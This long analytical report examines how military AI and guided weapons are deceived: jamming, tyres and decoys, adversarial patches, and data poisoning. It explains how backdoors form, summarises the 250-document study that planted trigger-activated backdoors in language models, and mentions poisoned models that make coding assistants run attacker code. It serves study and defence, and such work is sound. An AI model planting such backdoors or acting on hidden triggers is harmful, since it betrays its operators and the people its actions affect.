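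The record of the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one, is more mixed. Ukraine first used it in February 2023. Within weeks, bombs were missing by between 20 metres and about 1.2 kilometres, and RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* reports that leaked American documents had raised concerns about jamming by April. The manufacturer supplied a more resistant version in May. Russia then stepped up its countermeasures, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, although it was above 60 per cent for much of the year.

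Ukrainian officials disagreed about how much jamming had weakened the guided rockets that American HIMARS launchers fire. One told the Post that jamming had made HIMARS "completely ineffective" by the second year of the war. The same article reported that Kyiv still considered the rockets effective, although jamming caused them to miss by 15 metres or more. Both views can be right, because how much a miss matters depends on the target. A rocket that lands 15 metres off may still set fire to a large ammunition depot, but another official said that a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge lands in the water if it is off by ten metres.

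### What replaced satellite guidance

Ukraine had no single replacement. It sent drones to destroy known jammers before firing HIMARS rockets, and it asked its allies for M26 rockets, which have no guidance to jam and scatter small bombs over a wide area. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile performed better against jamming because it has two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* also lists laser guidance, which does not depend on the satellite signal, and software patches for some shells. Fibre-optic drones, which the Strategic Studies Institute of the US Army War College credits to Russian innovation, solve a different problem, the loss of the control link.

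Nearly 90 per cent of the American GBU-39 small-diameter bombs that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets. The assessments credited the bomb's small surface, which makes it hard to detect and intercept, but this explains its survival against air defences better than it explains its resistance to jamming. A ground-launched version did badly in Ukraine. The Pentagon's acquisition chief said that a weapon, which experts took to be this one, had failed for "multiple reasons", including jamming. The difference between the two versions suggests that misses may not all have the same cause.

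Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked in 2024 to become much less effective within a year. Patt estimated that a new weapon's peak efficiency lasts only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Both estimates are rough, but they reflect a contest in which each remedy gives the enemy something new to attack. For example, navigating by matching the view below against stored images defeats jamming, but it gives the enemy a reason to falsify the images.

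### Tyres, silhouettes and decoys

In the autumn of 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* explains the tyres as a defence against missiles. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow missiles and begun firing a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, and both reportedly find their targets at the end of a flight by comparing an infrared view with stored images. *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* suggests that tyres could break up the heat outline used for this matching. Some observers thought the tyres were crude armour against drones, but that explanation is weaker because crude drones had attacked the base before and no tyres had appeared then. Russia's Black Sea Fleet had also repainted some of its warships,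 which The War Zone thought was very likely for the same purpose.

In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore gave no figures and described the effect on models rather than Russia's motive. The War Zone treated the remark as confirmation of that motive, but a commander could have ordered the tyres for more than one reason. Moore was mainly concerned about speed, because if retraining a model takes six months, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day.

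Tyres placed on a bomber, if they work, do so by making it look unlike the pictures a model learned from. This is a distribution shift that an enemy has created on purpose. The tyres are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because nobody seems to have calculated where to put them. The method is therefore cheap, and the Russians can use it without knowing anything about the model.

Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, is a weak test of whether tyres can deceive an autonomous drone. Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near the bases. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) identified drones closing in on bombers with tyres on their wings, and on two A-50 radar aircraft, one covered with tyres and the other with what looked like sandbags. A spokesperson quoted by RBC-Ukraine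 said that neither the tyres nor the aircraft silhouettes painted on the runways had saved the real aircraft. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that people flew these drones remotely over Russian mobile phone networks, so the footage mainly shows that a human pilot can still recognise a bomber under tyres.

CSIS thinks that software probably helped with aiming and that its developers may have trained it on Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums. If so, the software would have had to cope with tyres that were presumably missing from the museum aircraft. Nobody has confirmed that software guided any of the strikes. The damage is also uncertain. Ukraine claimed 41 aircraft, but Meduza's *The impact of ‘Spiderweb’* (2025) judged that the losses were far smaller.

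An enemy can also use decoys to give sensors a false target, rather than hiding a real one with tyres. The War Zone reported painted outlines of Tu-95 bombers at Engels-2 and a painted submarine with a fake tower at a naval base, and wrote that Ukraine had used physical decoys more than Russia had. It gave no figures on how often either side's decoys worked. In a hypothetical case where a weapon cannot tell ten real launchers from the 30 decoys around them, an average of three in every four attacks will be wasted on decoys.

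An officer choosing targets from the same pictures would waste just as many weapons on decoys. Decoys are therefore an argument against autonomy only where a person would have noticed something the software missed, such as the absence of tracks, crew or movement. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, argued in 2024 that better algorithms were already making simple decoys useless, because an inflatable F-35 does not reproduce the activity around a real one. That may be true for a surveillance system that watches an airfield for weeks, but a small attack drone that sees a vehicle for a few seconds has much less information to compare.

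### RAND's tests of adversarial attacks

Researchers published thousands of papers on adversarial examples between 2013 and 2020. In one famous case, the pattern on a 3D-printed turtle made a model classify it as a rifle. In the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues asked whether an enemy could use such tricks in war. They imagined an American system searching for a valuable enemy object with cameras, radar and intercepted communications. Because the enemy wanted to hide the object, they tested attacks that cause false negatives. They left decoys for future work because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference.

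The first experiment measured how much an attacker needs to know about a neural network to fool it. The researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny images in ten classes such as dogs, trucks and ships. The network classified 73 per cent of unaltered images correctly. They then altered the images digitally, using either the network itself or a substitute they had built, in the hope that images that fooled the substitute would also fool the original.

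| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 per cent |
| The network's design | 15 per cent |
| The training data | 16 per cent |
| The training data and the design | 10 per cent |
| Everything, including the network's settings | 8 per cent |

An attacker with full knowledge of the network pushed its accuracy slightly below the 10 per cent expected from random guessing among ten equal classes. More surprisingly, an attacker who knew nothing about the network still cut its accuracy to 18 per cent, so secrecy gave little protection here. Blurring the attacker's own training images to imitate a difference in sensors raised the network's accuracy only to 20 per cent.

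These numbers do not apply to a weapon. The attacker could change every pixel, which an enemy outside the computer cannot do, and the network was deliberately simple. The researchers also suspected that the images were so uniform that any substitute would resemble the original. The experiment does establish that an attack can carry over from one model to another, so an enemy may not need to steal the one inside the weapon.

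For the second experiment, the researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They designed printed patches with complete knowledge of three detection models, which favoured the attacker. When they added the patches to the images digitally, detection fell nearly to zero in all three models. Printed patches on the real Jeep had much less effect. At 100 feet they could make a model detect the Jeep as two objects, but above roughly that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. The models also made mistakes without patches. One of them, trained on satellite images, often classified the Jeep as a building.

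Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that hiding something from distant surveillance would take a patch at least the size of a football field, which no moving vehicle could carry. Their reasoning is sound for the scenario they studied, an aircraft watching from many kilometres away. An attack drone flies right up to its target, but in Ukraine terminal guidance typically starts 400 to 500 metres out. A patch would have to be about 13 times as wide to look as large to the same camera at 400 metres as it does at 30. A patch that worked only in the last 30 metres would have about one second to affect a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour. Drones that search slowly at low height are more exposed to patches.

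The radar experiment was a simulation. Imaging radar builds a picture from reflected radio pulses. A corner reflector, a cheap three-sided metal shape, appears in that picture as a bright spot that can obscure whatever is beside it. The researchers trained a model to find and identify ten types of military vehicle, then added the calculated reflection of a one-foot-wide reflector. They scored the model by mean average precision, which gives credit only when the model locates a vehicle accurately and names the right type.

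| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57 per cent |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57 per cent |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32 per cent |
| The same, after retraining on such images | 56 per cent |

Retraining the model removed almost all of the damage, but only for reflectors in the position used in training. Larger reflectors might hide a vehicle altogether, but the researchers did not test them. They also considered reflectors a poor way to hide, because a cluster of bright spots shows a human analyst where to look. Transmitters that inject false radar echoes could fool both people and software, which would leave an enemy no reason to use a trick that works only on software.

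Simple methods also worked better in the tests on intercepted speech. A system that recognised speakers of Mandarin Chinese was right 82 per cent of the time. A calculated adversarial attack reduced that to 70 per cent, ordinary static to 56, and a lower sampling rate to 32. Even a 10 per cent cut in the sampling rate, which a listener would not notice, made the software significantly less accurate. The comparison is slightly unfair to the calculated attack, because its inventors designed it to disrupt transcription, not speaker recognition. Still, it supports the study's main conclusion that adversarial attacks meant to hide things posed less risk to the US military than academic papers implied, partly because cheaper methods often worked better.

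### One detection every 3.3 seconds

RAND's researchers also argued that a patch could fail even if it almost always worked. Suppose a moving vehicle somehow carried a patch that hid it in 99 per cent of video frames. The camera records 30 frames a second and the model sees the vehicle in one frame out of 100, so it detects the vehicle on average once every

100 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 seconds.

The researchers thought this was enough for clever software to follow the vehicle. According to a note to the study, the calculation assumes uncorrelated errors, so success in one frame has no bearing on the next. That is doubtful, because frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical. A vehicle moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels only 33 centimetres between them, so a patch that fools the model once will probably fool it again.

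This can have a large effect. Suppose a drone watches the vehicle for ten seconds and the patch still hides the vehicle in 99 per cent of frames overall, but each success or failure lasts for a fixed period before the next outcome is drawn at random.

| Each result lasts | Average time between detections | Chance of any detection in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 3.3 seconds | 95 per cent |
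| One second | 100 seconds | 10 per cent |
| Five seconds | 500 seconds | 2 per cent |

In the first row the drone has 300 separate chances, and the probability that the patch defeats all of them is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. In the last row it has only two chances. Persistent errors help the searcher in one respect, since five unbroken seconds of detection give software much more evidence than a single frame, which many tracking programs ignore as a likely false alarm. If the errors were independent and the software required two detections in a row, it would get them only about once every five and a half minutes.

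The 2025 review by Zhang and colleagues has some evidence on how long errors would last on a real battlefield. A printed patch tends to work only intermittently, because its pattern is fixed while distance, angle and light change as the vehicles move. In one study they describe, sustaining a false prediction of another vehicle's path for six frames was substantially harder than producing it for one. They also point out that tracking software tolerates occasional missed detections, so an attack that hides an object has to keep working. RAND's argument is therefore weakest for a vehicle that a drone has not yet found and strongest for one it is already following, because one detection every few seconds can maintain an existing track.

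### From a fooled sensor to a wrong action

RAND's study is four years old, and later research also covers what happens after an attack fools a model. Zhang and colleagues analysed 121 papers and drew a graph for each attack, showing how a false reading would pass through detection, tracking, prediction and planning before the vehicle did anything wrong. The error may disappear or grow at each step.

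Their example is an attack on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. False pulses can make a car's software detect another car that does not exist. To cause hard braking directly, the false car has to appear very close, and placing one within five metres is difficult against modern sensors. A false car that appears further away and moves is more practical. The tracking software follows it, and the prediction software extends its path until it crosses the real car's path. The planning software then brakes, even though the false car is too far away to cause hard braking directly.

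More often, the later steps hinder the attacker. For instance, an object that vanishes from the lidar data may still be visible to the camera. Yet researchers had tested only four of the review's 59 attacks on detection or localisation against a system that combines sensors. For many of the attacks, they also assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model. Both findings support RAND's suspicion that published success rates exaggerate the danger.

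Some physical tests suggest the opposite, although most are older than RAND's study. The review describes printed patches that researchers optimised over many distances and angles so that they would still work when the view changed, which was the weakness RAND found with the Jeep. One team made a physical object that both a camera and a lidar failed to detect. Another, in what the review calls the first physical demonstration of its kind, placed objects around a parked car and caused errors that could make a driverless car brake hard for the parked one. Some drones use a downward-facing camera to hold their position. Light projected onto the ground can create false features for the camera to follow, which makes the drone drift, especially indoors or close to the ground. Xiao and colleagues conclude that no standard feature of such systems, including the combination of several sensors, gives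 a complete defence.

The effect of deceiving a sensor also depends on how the whole machine makes decisions. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026), a theoretical work in progress, models a driverless car as a set of states, such as keeping its lane, slowing down and stopping. In each state, an attacker has some probability of forcing a chosen action, and otherwise the car acts as it normally would. An attacker who wants the car to stop might show its camera a false obstacle. A cautious car slows down and eventually stops, but a car tuned to keep moving drives round the obstacle.

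For example, if the false obstacle fools the camera 80 per cent of the time and the cautious car brakes for 90 per cent of the obstacles it detects, the trick works in 72 per cent of attempts. If the other car brakes for only 10 per cent of the obstacles it detects, the trick works in 8 per cent. A test of the camera's model alone would give both cars the same score. Choi and colleagues have not tried their method on a physical vehicle, and they assume the attacker knows the car's states completely.

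Most of this research concerns expensive vehicles with several sensors, but cheap attack drones give the enemy more advantages. A drone that relies on one camera has no second sensor to check the camera against. Drones that crash or fail to explode also let the enemy study their software, as Ukrainian investigators did with the unencrypted computer from the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia. Recovering a model this way would move an attacker from the top row of RAND's knowledge table to the bottom.

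An army at war may still have little use for calculated patches. Jamming has a documented record of disrupting weapons in Ukraine, and tyres cost almost nothing. A patch has to suit a particular model and work through mud, smoke and changing light, and its makers may have to start again when the developers retrain the model. It would be most worthwhile against a weapon that an enemy fields in large numbers with identical software.

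## Whether an enemy can corrupt the training data

Retraining a model can stop an adversarial patch from working, but retraining requires new examples, and an enemy who can influence those examples can influence what the model learns. Researchers have shown this with road signs, chatbots and small collections of tank pictures. How far their results apply to a weapon depends mostly on who can access its training data and how closely anyone checks it.

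### How poisoning differs from deceiving a finished model

Poisoning changes a model's parameters, while an adversarial example changes only what a sensor records. The fault from poisoning is therefore in every copy of the model and stays there until someone retrains or replaces the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by the stage of a system's life at which they happen.

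Two experiments with stop signs show the difference between corrupting a model's training data and fooling a model trained on clean data. In *BadNets*, an early study of backdoors published in 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg poisoned a model's training pictures. Smith and Ingram (2025) report in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that the model mistook a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed-limit sign but otherwise behaved normally. Around the same time, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign and got much the same mistake from a model that nobody had tampered with.

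*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), uses the stickers to illustrate how a trigger can activate "latent poisoning". The example is misleading because Eykholt's team deceived a finished model without poisoning its training data. They had to design their stickers around a weakness the model already had, whereas Gu and colleagues created the weakness and could choose which mark would exploit it.

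A simplified model shows how a backdoor forms. Suppose the model adds up evidence and answers "truck" if the total is positive and "tank" if it is negative. A tank's shape contributes −4. An enemy slips several hundred pictures into the training data that show tanks with a white triangle and carry the label "truck". Training adjusts the settings to reduce errors, and the easiest way to get these pictures "right" is to give the triangle a large positive weight, such as +6:

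- tank without a triangle: −4, so "tank"
- tank with a triangle: −4 + 6 = +2, so "truck"

The new rule causes no errors on the other pictures, because none of them contains a triangle. So a test without triangles would not reveal the problem.

Anyone who looks at these pictures can see that the labels are false. In a "clean-label" attack, the labels stay correct and the attacker slightly changes the pictures. An intruder with access to the model itself can alter its settings directly, which Hershkovitz calls model poisoning.

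### From collection to retraining

US Army documents quoted by Biometric Update in 2020 called the security of AI "dependent on the security of the entire data and training pipeline". Many people can touch that pipeline:

| Stage | Who could interfere | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting public pictures | Anyone who can post or edit them | Pictures and captions |
| Collecting with military sensors | Enemy forces in view | The scene |
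| Labelling | Contractors' staff, or intruders in their systems | Labels |
| Sharing with allies | Insiders or intruders in any partner country | Pictures, labels and records of their origin |
| Reusing a public model | Whoever trained or uploaded it | The model's settings, or code in its file |
| Retraining on battlefield footage | Enemy forces in view, or insiders | The scene and labels |

Armed forces use public material because military pictures are scarce. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO wrote in *AutoDetect* (2025) that developing military recognition software without public data or ready-made models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. Hershkovitz concludes that an enemy can influence a classified model without entering a classified network.

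An enemy can also stage scenes for the sensors to record. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that an adversary might fix patches to vehicles or buildings it expects the other side to photograph. The enemy would then control the scene but not the label. If an analyst correctly labels a patched tank as a tank, the model learns from the picture to recognise patched tanks, which helps the side training it.

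Staging does harm if it also fools the analysts who label the data. If they label decoys as real launchers, the data would train a model to identify decoys as launchers. Staging could also do harm even if every label were correct. If an enemy's trucks carried a certain marking for months and its tanks never did, a model might learn to associate the marking with trucks, and the enemy could later put it on tanks so that the model mistakes them for trucks. But many units would have to follow the scheme, and a model that can already tell the vehicles apart by shape might ignore the marking.

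Sharing data among allies also has both benefits and risks. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, writes that the alliance's digital plans include a "secured data-sharing ecosystem". Pictures from several countries would cover more kinds of terrain and weather, which should reduce distribution shift. But each ally would depend on the security of whichever partner collected and labelled the pictures, and one poisoned collection could corrupt several countries' models.

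Anyone who reuses a public model also has to trust the data its makers used. According to Hershkovitz, defence and intelligence agencies frequently fine-tune such models, training them further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, report that people found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024, and that others were still appearing a year later. These files contained code that could run when somebody loaded them, so the danger was ordinary malware rather than corrupted training data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, describe a way to combine the two by using poisoned data sets or saved models to make AI coding assistants run an attacker's code.

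Drones carry small computers, like the Jetson boards in the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, so engineers often compress a model to fit, for example by storing its settings less precisely. Smith and Ingram cite research in which the compression itself activated a backdoor. Testers who examined only the full-size model could miss the backdoor.

Using few examples lets Ukrainian companies quickly retrain their small models on battlefield footage, but it also makes retraining riskier because each example has more influence on the result. Hurried staff have less time to check the examples, and the enemy knows roughly where the cameras are pointed.

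### Tests on pictures of military vehicles

Seven researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency tested poisoning as one of three ways to sabotage machine learning. According to the Finnish electronics magazine ETN, they altered training pictures so that a model classified some tanks as cars. The attack worked because a saboteur can guess roughly what kind of system the victim has, and anyone can download the large public picture collections used for training. ETN gives no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the method works. The researchers also chose what went into the training data, whereas a real saboteur would have to find a way to get altered pictures into it.

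In the Dutch test, Liezenga and colleagues assembled 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks from public sources. They added a small coloured patch to some of the training pictures and changed the labels there to "military truck". Then they fine-tuned two widely used detection models on the altered dataset. The attack succeeded if the model labelled another object as a military truck when the patch was in the picture.

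The researchers tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide. The table gives the range of results for YOLOv10, the newer of the two models. The F1 score, out of 100, falls when a model produces more false positives or false negatives.

| Training pictures poisoned | F1 score on clean pictures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | Not applicable |
| 20 per cent | 88–92 | 5–10 per cent |
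| 30 per cent | 80–86 | 17–39 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 65–77 | 37–50 per cent |

The attack had a high success rate only when it also did obvious damage to the model. A developer who saw the F1 score fall from 95 to 70 would look for a reason. Against the older model, YOLOv3, the attack succeeded 52 per cent of the time with 40 per cent of the training pictures poisoned, but the model's F1 score fell from 94 to about 72.

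Even these success rates may overstate how well the attack worked. The models often gave clean pictures as many false "military truck" labels as patched ones, or more. They had apparently learned from the wrong labels that many kinds of vehicle are military trucks, without learning much about the patch. This is sabotage but hardly a backdoor, because the models make the error with or without the patch.

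The test does not rule out a better attack. The original version of this method, published by other researchers in 2022, succeeded 76 per cent of the time on one collection of everyday pictures and 49 per cent on another, with 30 per cent of the pictures poisoned. Liezenga and colleagues think stealthier attacks, which so far work on models that label a whole picture, would be much more dangerous if someone adapted them to detectors.

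Their own pictures were mostly taken from the ground and showed large objects, unlike a drone's view, and they added the patches digitally. A trigger on a real vehicle would face some of the same limits as RAND's printed patches, which stopped working once the camera was too far away to resolve them. But a backdoor gives the enemy more freedom, because the trigger can be a large, plain shape.

### The study of 250 documents

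The best-known poisoning experiment concerns large language models, the kind behind chatbots. Souly, Rando and colleagues asked in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) whether larger models are harder to poison because they train on more clean text. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

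The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable settings). They trained each size on a standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or part of one. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times, for 72 models in all.

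With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every size, and the models produced gibberish after the trigger but normal text without it. With 100, it did not work. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the successful dose was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

That was 0.0035 per cent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of this length.

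The triangle example suggests one reason the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Clean text does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to contradict the false rule. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on the attack's success.

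The study does not show that 250 pictures would give an enemy control of a drone. Gibberish is simple to teach, and the researchers left open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. They also inserted the documents themselves, and did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The result is more relevant to software that summarises reports for intelligence analysts, because its underlying model was probably trained on much of the public web.

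*The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, a July 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, uses the figure of 250 to show how fragile such models are. Its claim that complete retraining is the only remedy for a poisoned model goes too far. When Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned model on more clean text, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German slowly weakened. In image recognition, *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that fine-tuning on trusted, clean data could greatly reduce a backdoor's effect, even if the defender did not know how the attacker had made it.

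### Why a small collection is harder to poison

The Dutch attack needed 30 or 40 per cent of the data and the British-led one a tiny fraction of one per cent, but the absolute numbers are closer. Forty per cent of the Dutch collection is at most about 580 pictures, and 20 per cent is at most about 290. However, a few hundred bad examples are easy to notice in a collection of that size and almost invisible in a very large one.

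If inspectors open *n* items at random from a collection in which a fraction *p* is poisoned, the chance that they open at least one poisoned item is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The second and third collections below are hypothetical, though the third is about the size of the largest model's training text.

| Collection | Poisoned items | Items checked | Chance of opening a poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|
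| 1,456 pictures | 291 | 20 | 99 per cent |
| 100,000 pictures | 250 | 1,000 | 92 per cent |
| 260 million documents | 250 | 10,000 | 1 per cent |

The inspectors also have to recognise a poisoned image when they see one. A tank labelled "truck" is easy to spot, but a clean-label attack might get past them. An army that builds a modest collection and has people inspect it still gets a good deal of protection, but it loses some of that protection if it starts from a public model someone else trained on millions of pictures.

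Software can help filter out poisoned pictures. Liezenga and colleagues built a detector that looks for areas of a picture that are unusually hard to reconstruct. When the patches were 25 pixels wide, it would rank a random poisoned picture from the military collection as more suspicious than a random clean one about 94 per cent of the time. With 10-pixel patches, it did little better than guessing. In the poisoning test, a 10-pixel patch had produced the highest success rate, 39 per cent, among the attacks that poisoned 30 per cent of the pictures.

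Someone testing a finished model for a backdoor does not know what trigger to look for. Sawers (2026) describes work by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, in which researchers planted triggers in models to see whether they could detect the compromised ones.

### A proposal to poison rivals' data

The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) proposes that the United States secretly poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wrote it in a personal capacity for a West Point website on the law of war. He wants the president to authorise the operations under Title 50, the part of US law that covers covert action. That would require a formal presidential finding and notice to Congress, and the operations could start in peacetime.

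Conti acknowledges that access would be hard. Conti thinks an engineer inside the rival's programme would give the best chance of success, but calls this the most difficult and riskiest method. The alternatives include poisoning the data gradually, so that small distortions add up, and planting a backdoor. Conti expects China and Russia to resist by checking their data sets, securing their suppliers and monitoring their models for odd behaviour.

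Conti's article says only that poisoning may make misidentification statistically more likely, and rejects the claim that it would "ensure misidentification." Much of the expected benefit comes from making a rival distrust its targeting software, which might lead it to go back to slower human decisions.

Conti uses the law of armed conflict as a guide, while accepting that it does not bind such operations in peacetime. Conti argues that planners should poison only systems with a military purpose, and should design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. These limits are the weakest part of the proposal, because a target-recognition model that has learned to ignore American vehicles may also have learned to misidentify buses. The Dutch models made this kind of general mistake on clean pictures. The United States could not test the rival's finished weapon for such errors,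 and the rival might retrain it later. Conti recognises that if a corrupted weapon killed civilians, its owner could blame the United States.

Retaliation is another difficulty. Conti describes the United States as particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. If both sides poison data, the side that depends less on data it does not control suffers less friction, and by Conti's account that may not be the United States.

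### The INSS memorandum

In an INSS memorandum dated April 2026 and put online in July, Hershkovitz calls data poisoning a major strategic vulnerability because governments and armies increasingly depend on data and models they do not control. One corrupted public resource could affect thousands of systems. Poisoning takes little effort compared with finding and repairing the damage, and a backdoor could stay dormant until a crisis.

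The memorandum's military examples include missed enemy forces, attacks on friendly troops and supply software that slowly becomes less efficient. Hershkovitz thinks satellites are especially exposed, because people often have no independent way to check what a satellite's software reports. Like Conti, Hershkovitz expects suspicion alone to slow decisions. The memorandum advises institutions to assume some poisoning will happen and to plan how to work when they cannot fully trust a model.

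That is sensible advice, but the evidence for the military danger is weaker than the memorandum's tone suggests. The executive summary describes poisoning as "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", while a later chapter says that such attacks remain "largely theoretical" in language models already in use. The four main cases, none of which involves a weapon, are a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016, the manipulation of Wikipedia and of a public image collection, a Russian-linked propaganda network, and a medical research study on doses of the drug warfarin. The memorandum also cites Conti's article for several of its military claims, so the two publications don't independently support each other.

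### When ordinary hacking is easier

Smith and Ingram argue that cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the models, if the attacker has access to the system. An intruder inside a drone maker's network could alter the model's settings, slow the software down or flood it with false alarms. The intruder would not have to guess what the model will learn from a few hundred pictures and could see at once whether the change had worked.

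Attackers have used these methods for longer. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to a public software library under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a tool many developers use to build models. Some computers installed it instead of the real component, and it sent user names and files to the attacker. Kunertova concludes that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, and that people remain the weakest element because they fall for false messages and other deceptions.

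The condition about access matters a great deal. Poisoning is most useful to an enemy who cannot break in but can post pictures online or drive vehicles past a camera. That enemy also has the least control over the result. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the poisoned pictures enter the training data, a 50 per cent chance that they survive filtering, a 50 per cent chance that the backdoor survives later training, and a 40 per cent chance that the trigger works through mud and distance. The whole attempt then succeeds

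0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 3 per cent

of the time. No general would plan an offensive around those odds, but an intelligence service might make dozens of cheap attempts. It would still have trouble learning which of them had worked, because armies keep their models secret and using a trigger to check might give it away.

### Whether it has happened in war

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an enemy poisoning the training data of a weapon used in battle. In 2023 the Swedish researchers saw few signs that anyone was using the attacks they had studied, though they feared this would change. According to the Breaking Defense article, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems. In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco (2026) treats data corruption as a military strategy that AI analysis "opens the door" to.

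The closest documented activity is propaganda. According to Breaking Defense, researchers at the Atlantic Council found material from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. A major public model reproduced some of it almost word for word. Such material could mislead an analyst who asks a chatbot about Ukraine, but it would not affect a drone's ability to tell a tank from a truck.

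The lack of a confirmed case of corrupted training data is weaker evidence that it hasn't happened than it would be for jamming, which pilots notice immediately. Kunertova warns that outside interference with complex AI systems can be hard to tell from a malfunction. A drone that misses because of a backdoor looks much like one that misses because of snow, and the impact usually destroys its computer. An army that found a backdoor would have good reason to keep quiet, since announcing it would let the enemy know to plant another.

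## Outdated records, false reports and whether human review catches them

Data can also be wrong because someone failed to update it or misread it. Armed forces usually rely on human reviewers to catch such errors before anyone acts on them. Two cases from the American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, help show how reliable that review is. An outdated record contributed to a strike on a school, and a false intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Neither case appears to have involved an autonomous weapon, because people made the decisions.

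### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations. But the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reported that day in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Public information about the cause comes mostly from anonymous officials and leaked preliminary findings, and a final report could change it.

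Reported death tolls from the Minab school strike differ. Crust News gives the prosecutor's final count as 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In June, ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) put the total at more than 165. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, but it also comes from an Iranian official. It includes 73 boys, which is hard to reconcile with news reports that call the school all-girls.

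Satellite images from 2013 show the school in the same compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites the Los Angeles Times as reporting that this tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The analyst's note therefore never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry that classified it as a naval facility.

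The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Outdated records were already a problem in the mid-2010s, when some American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, GAO reported long-standing deficiencies in the system.

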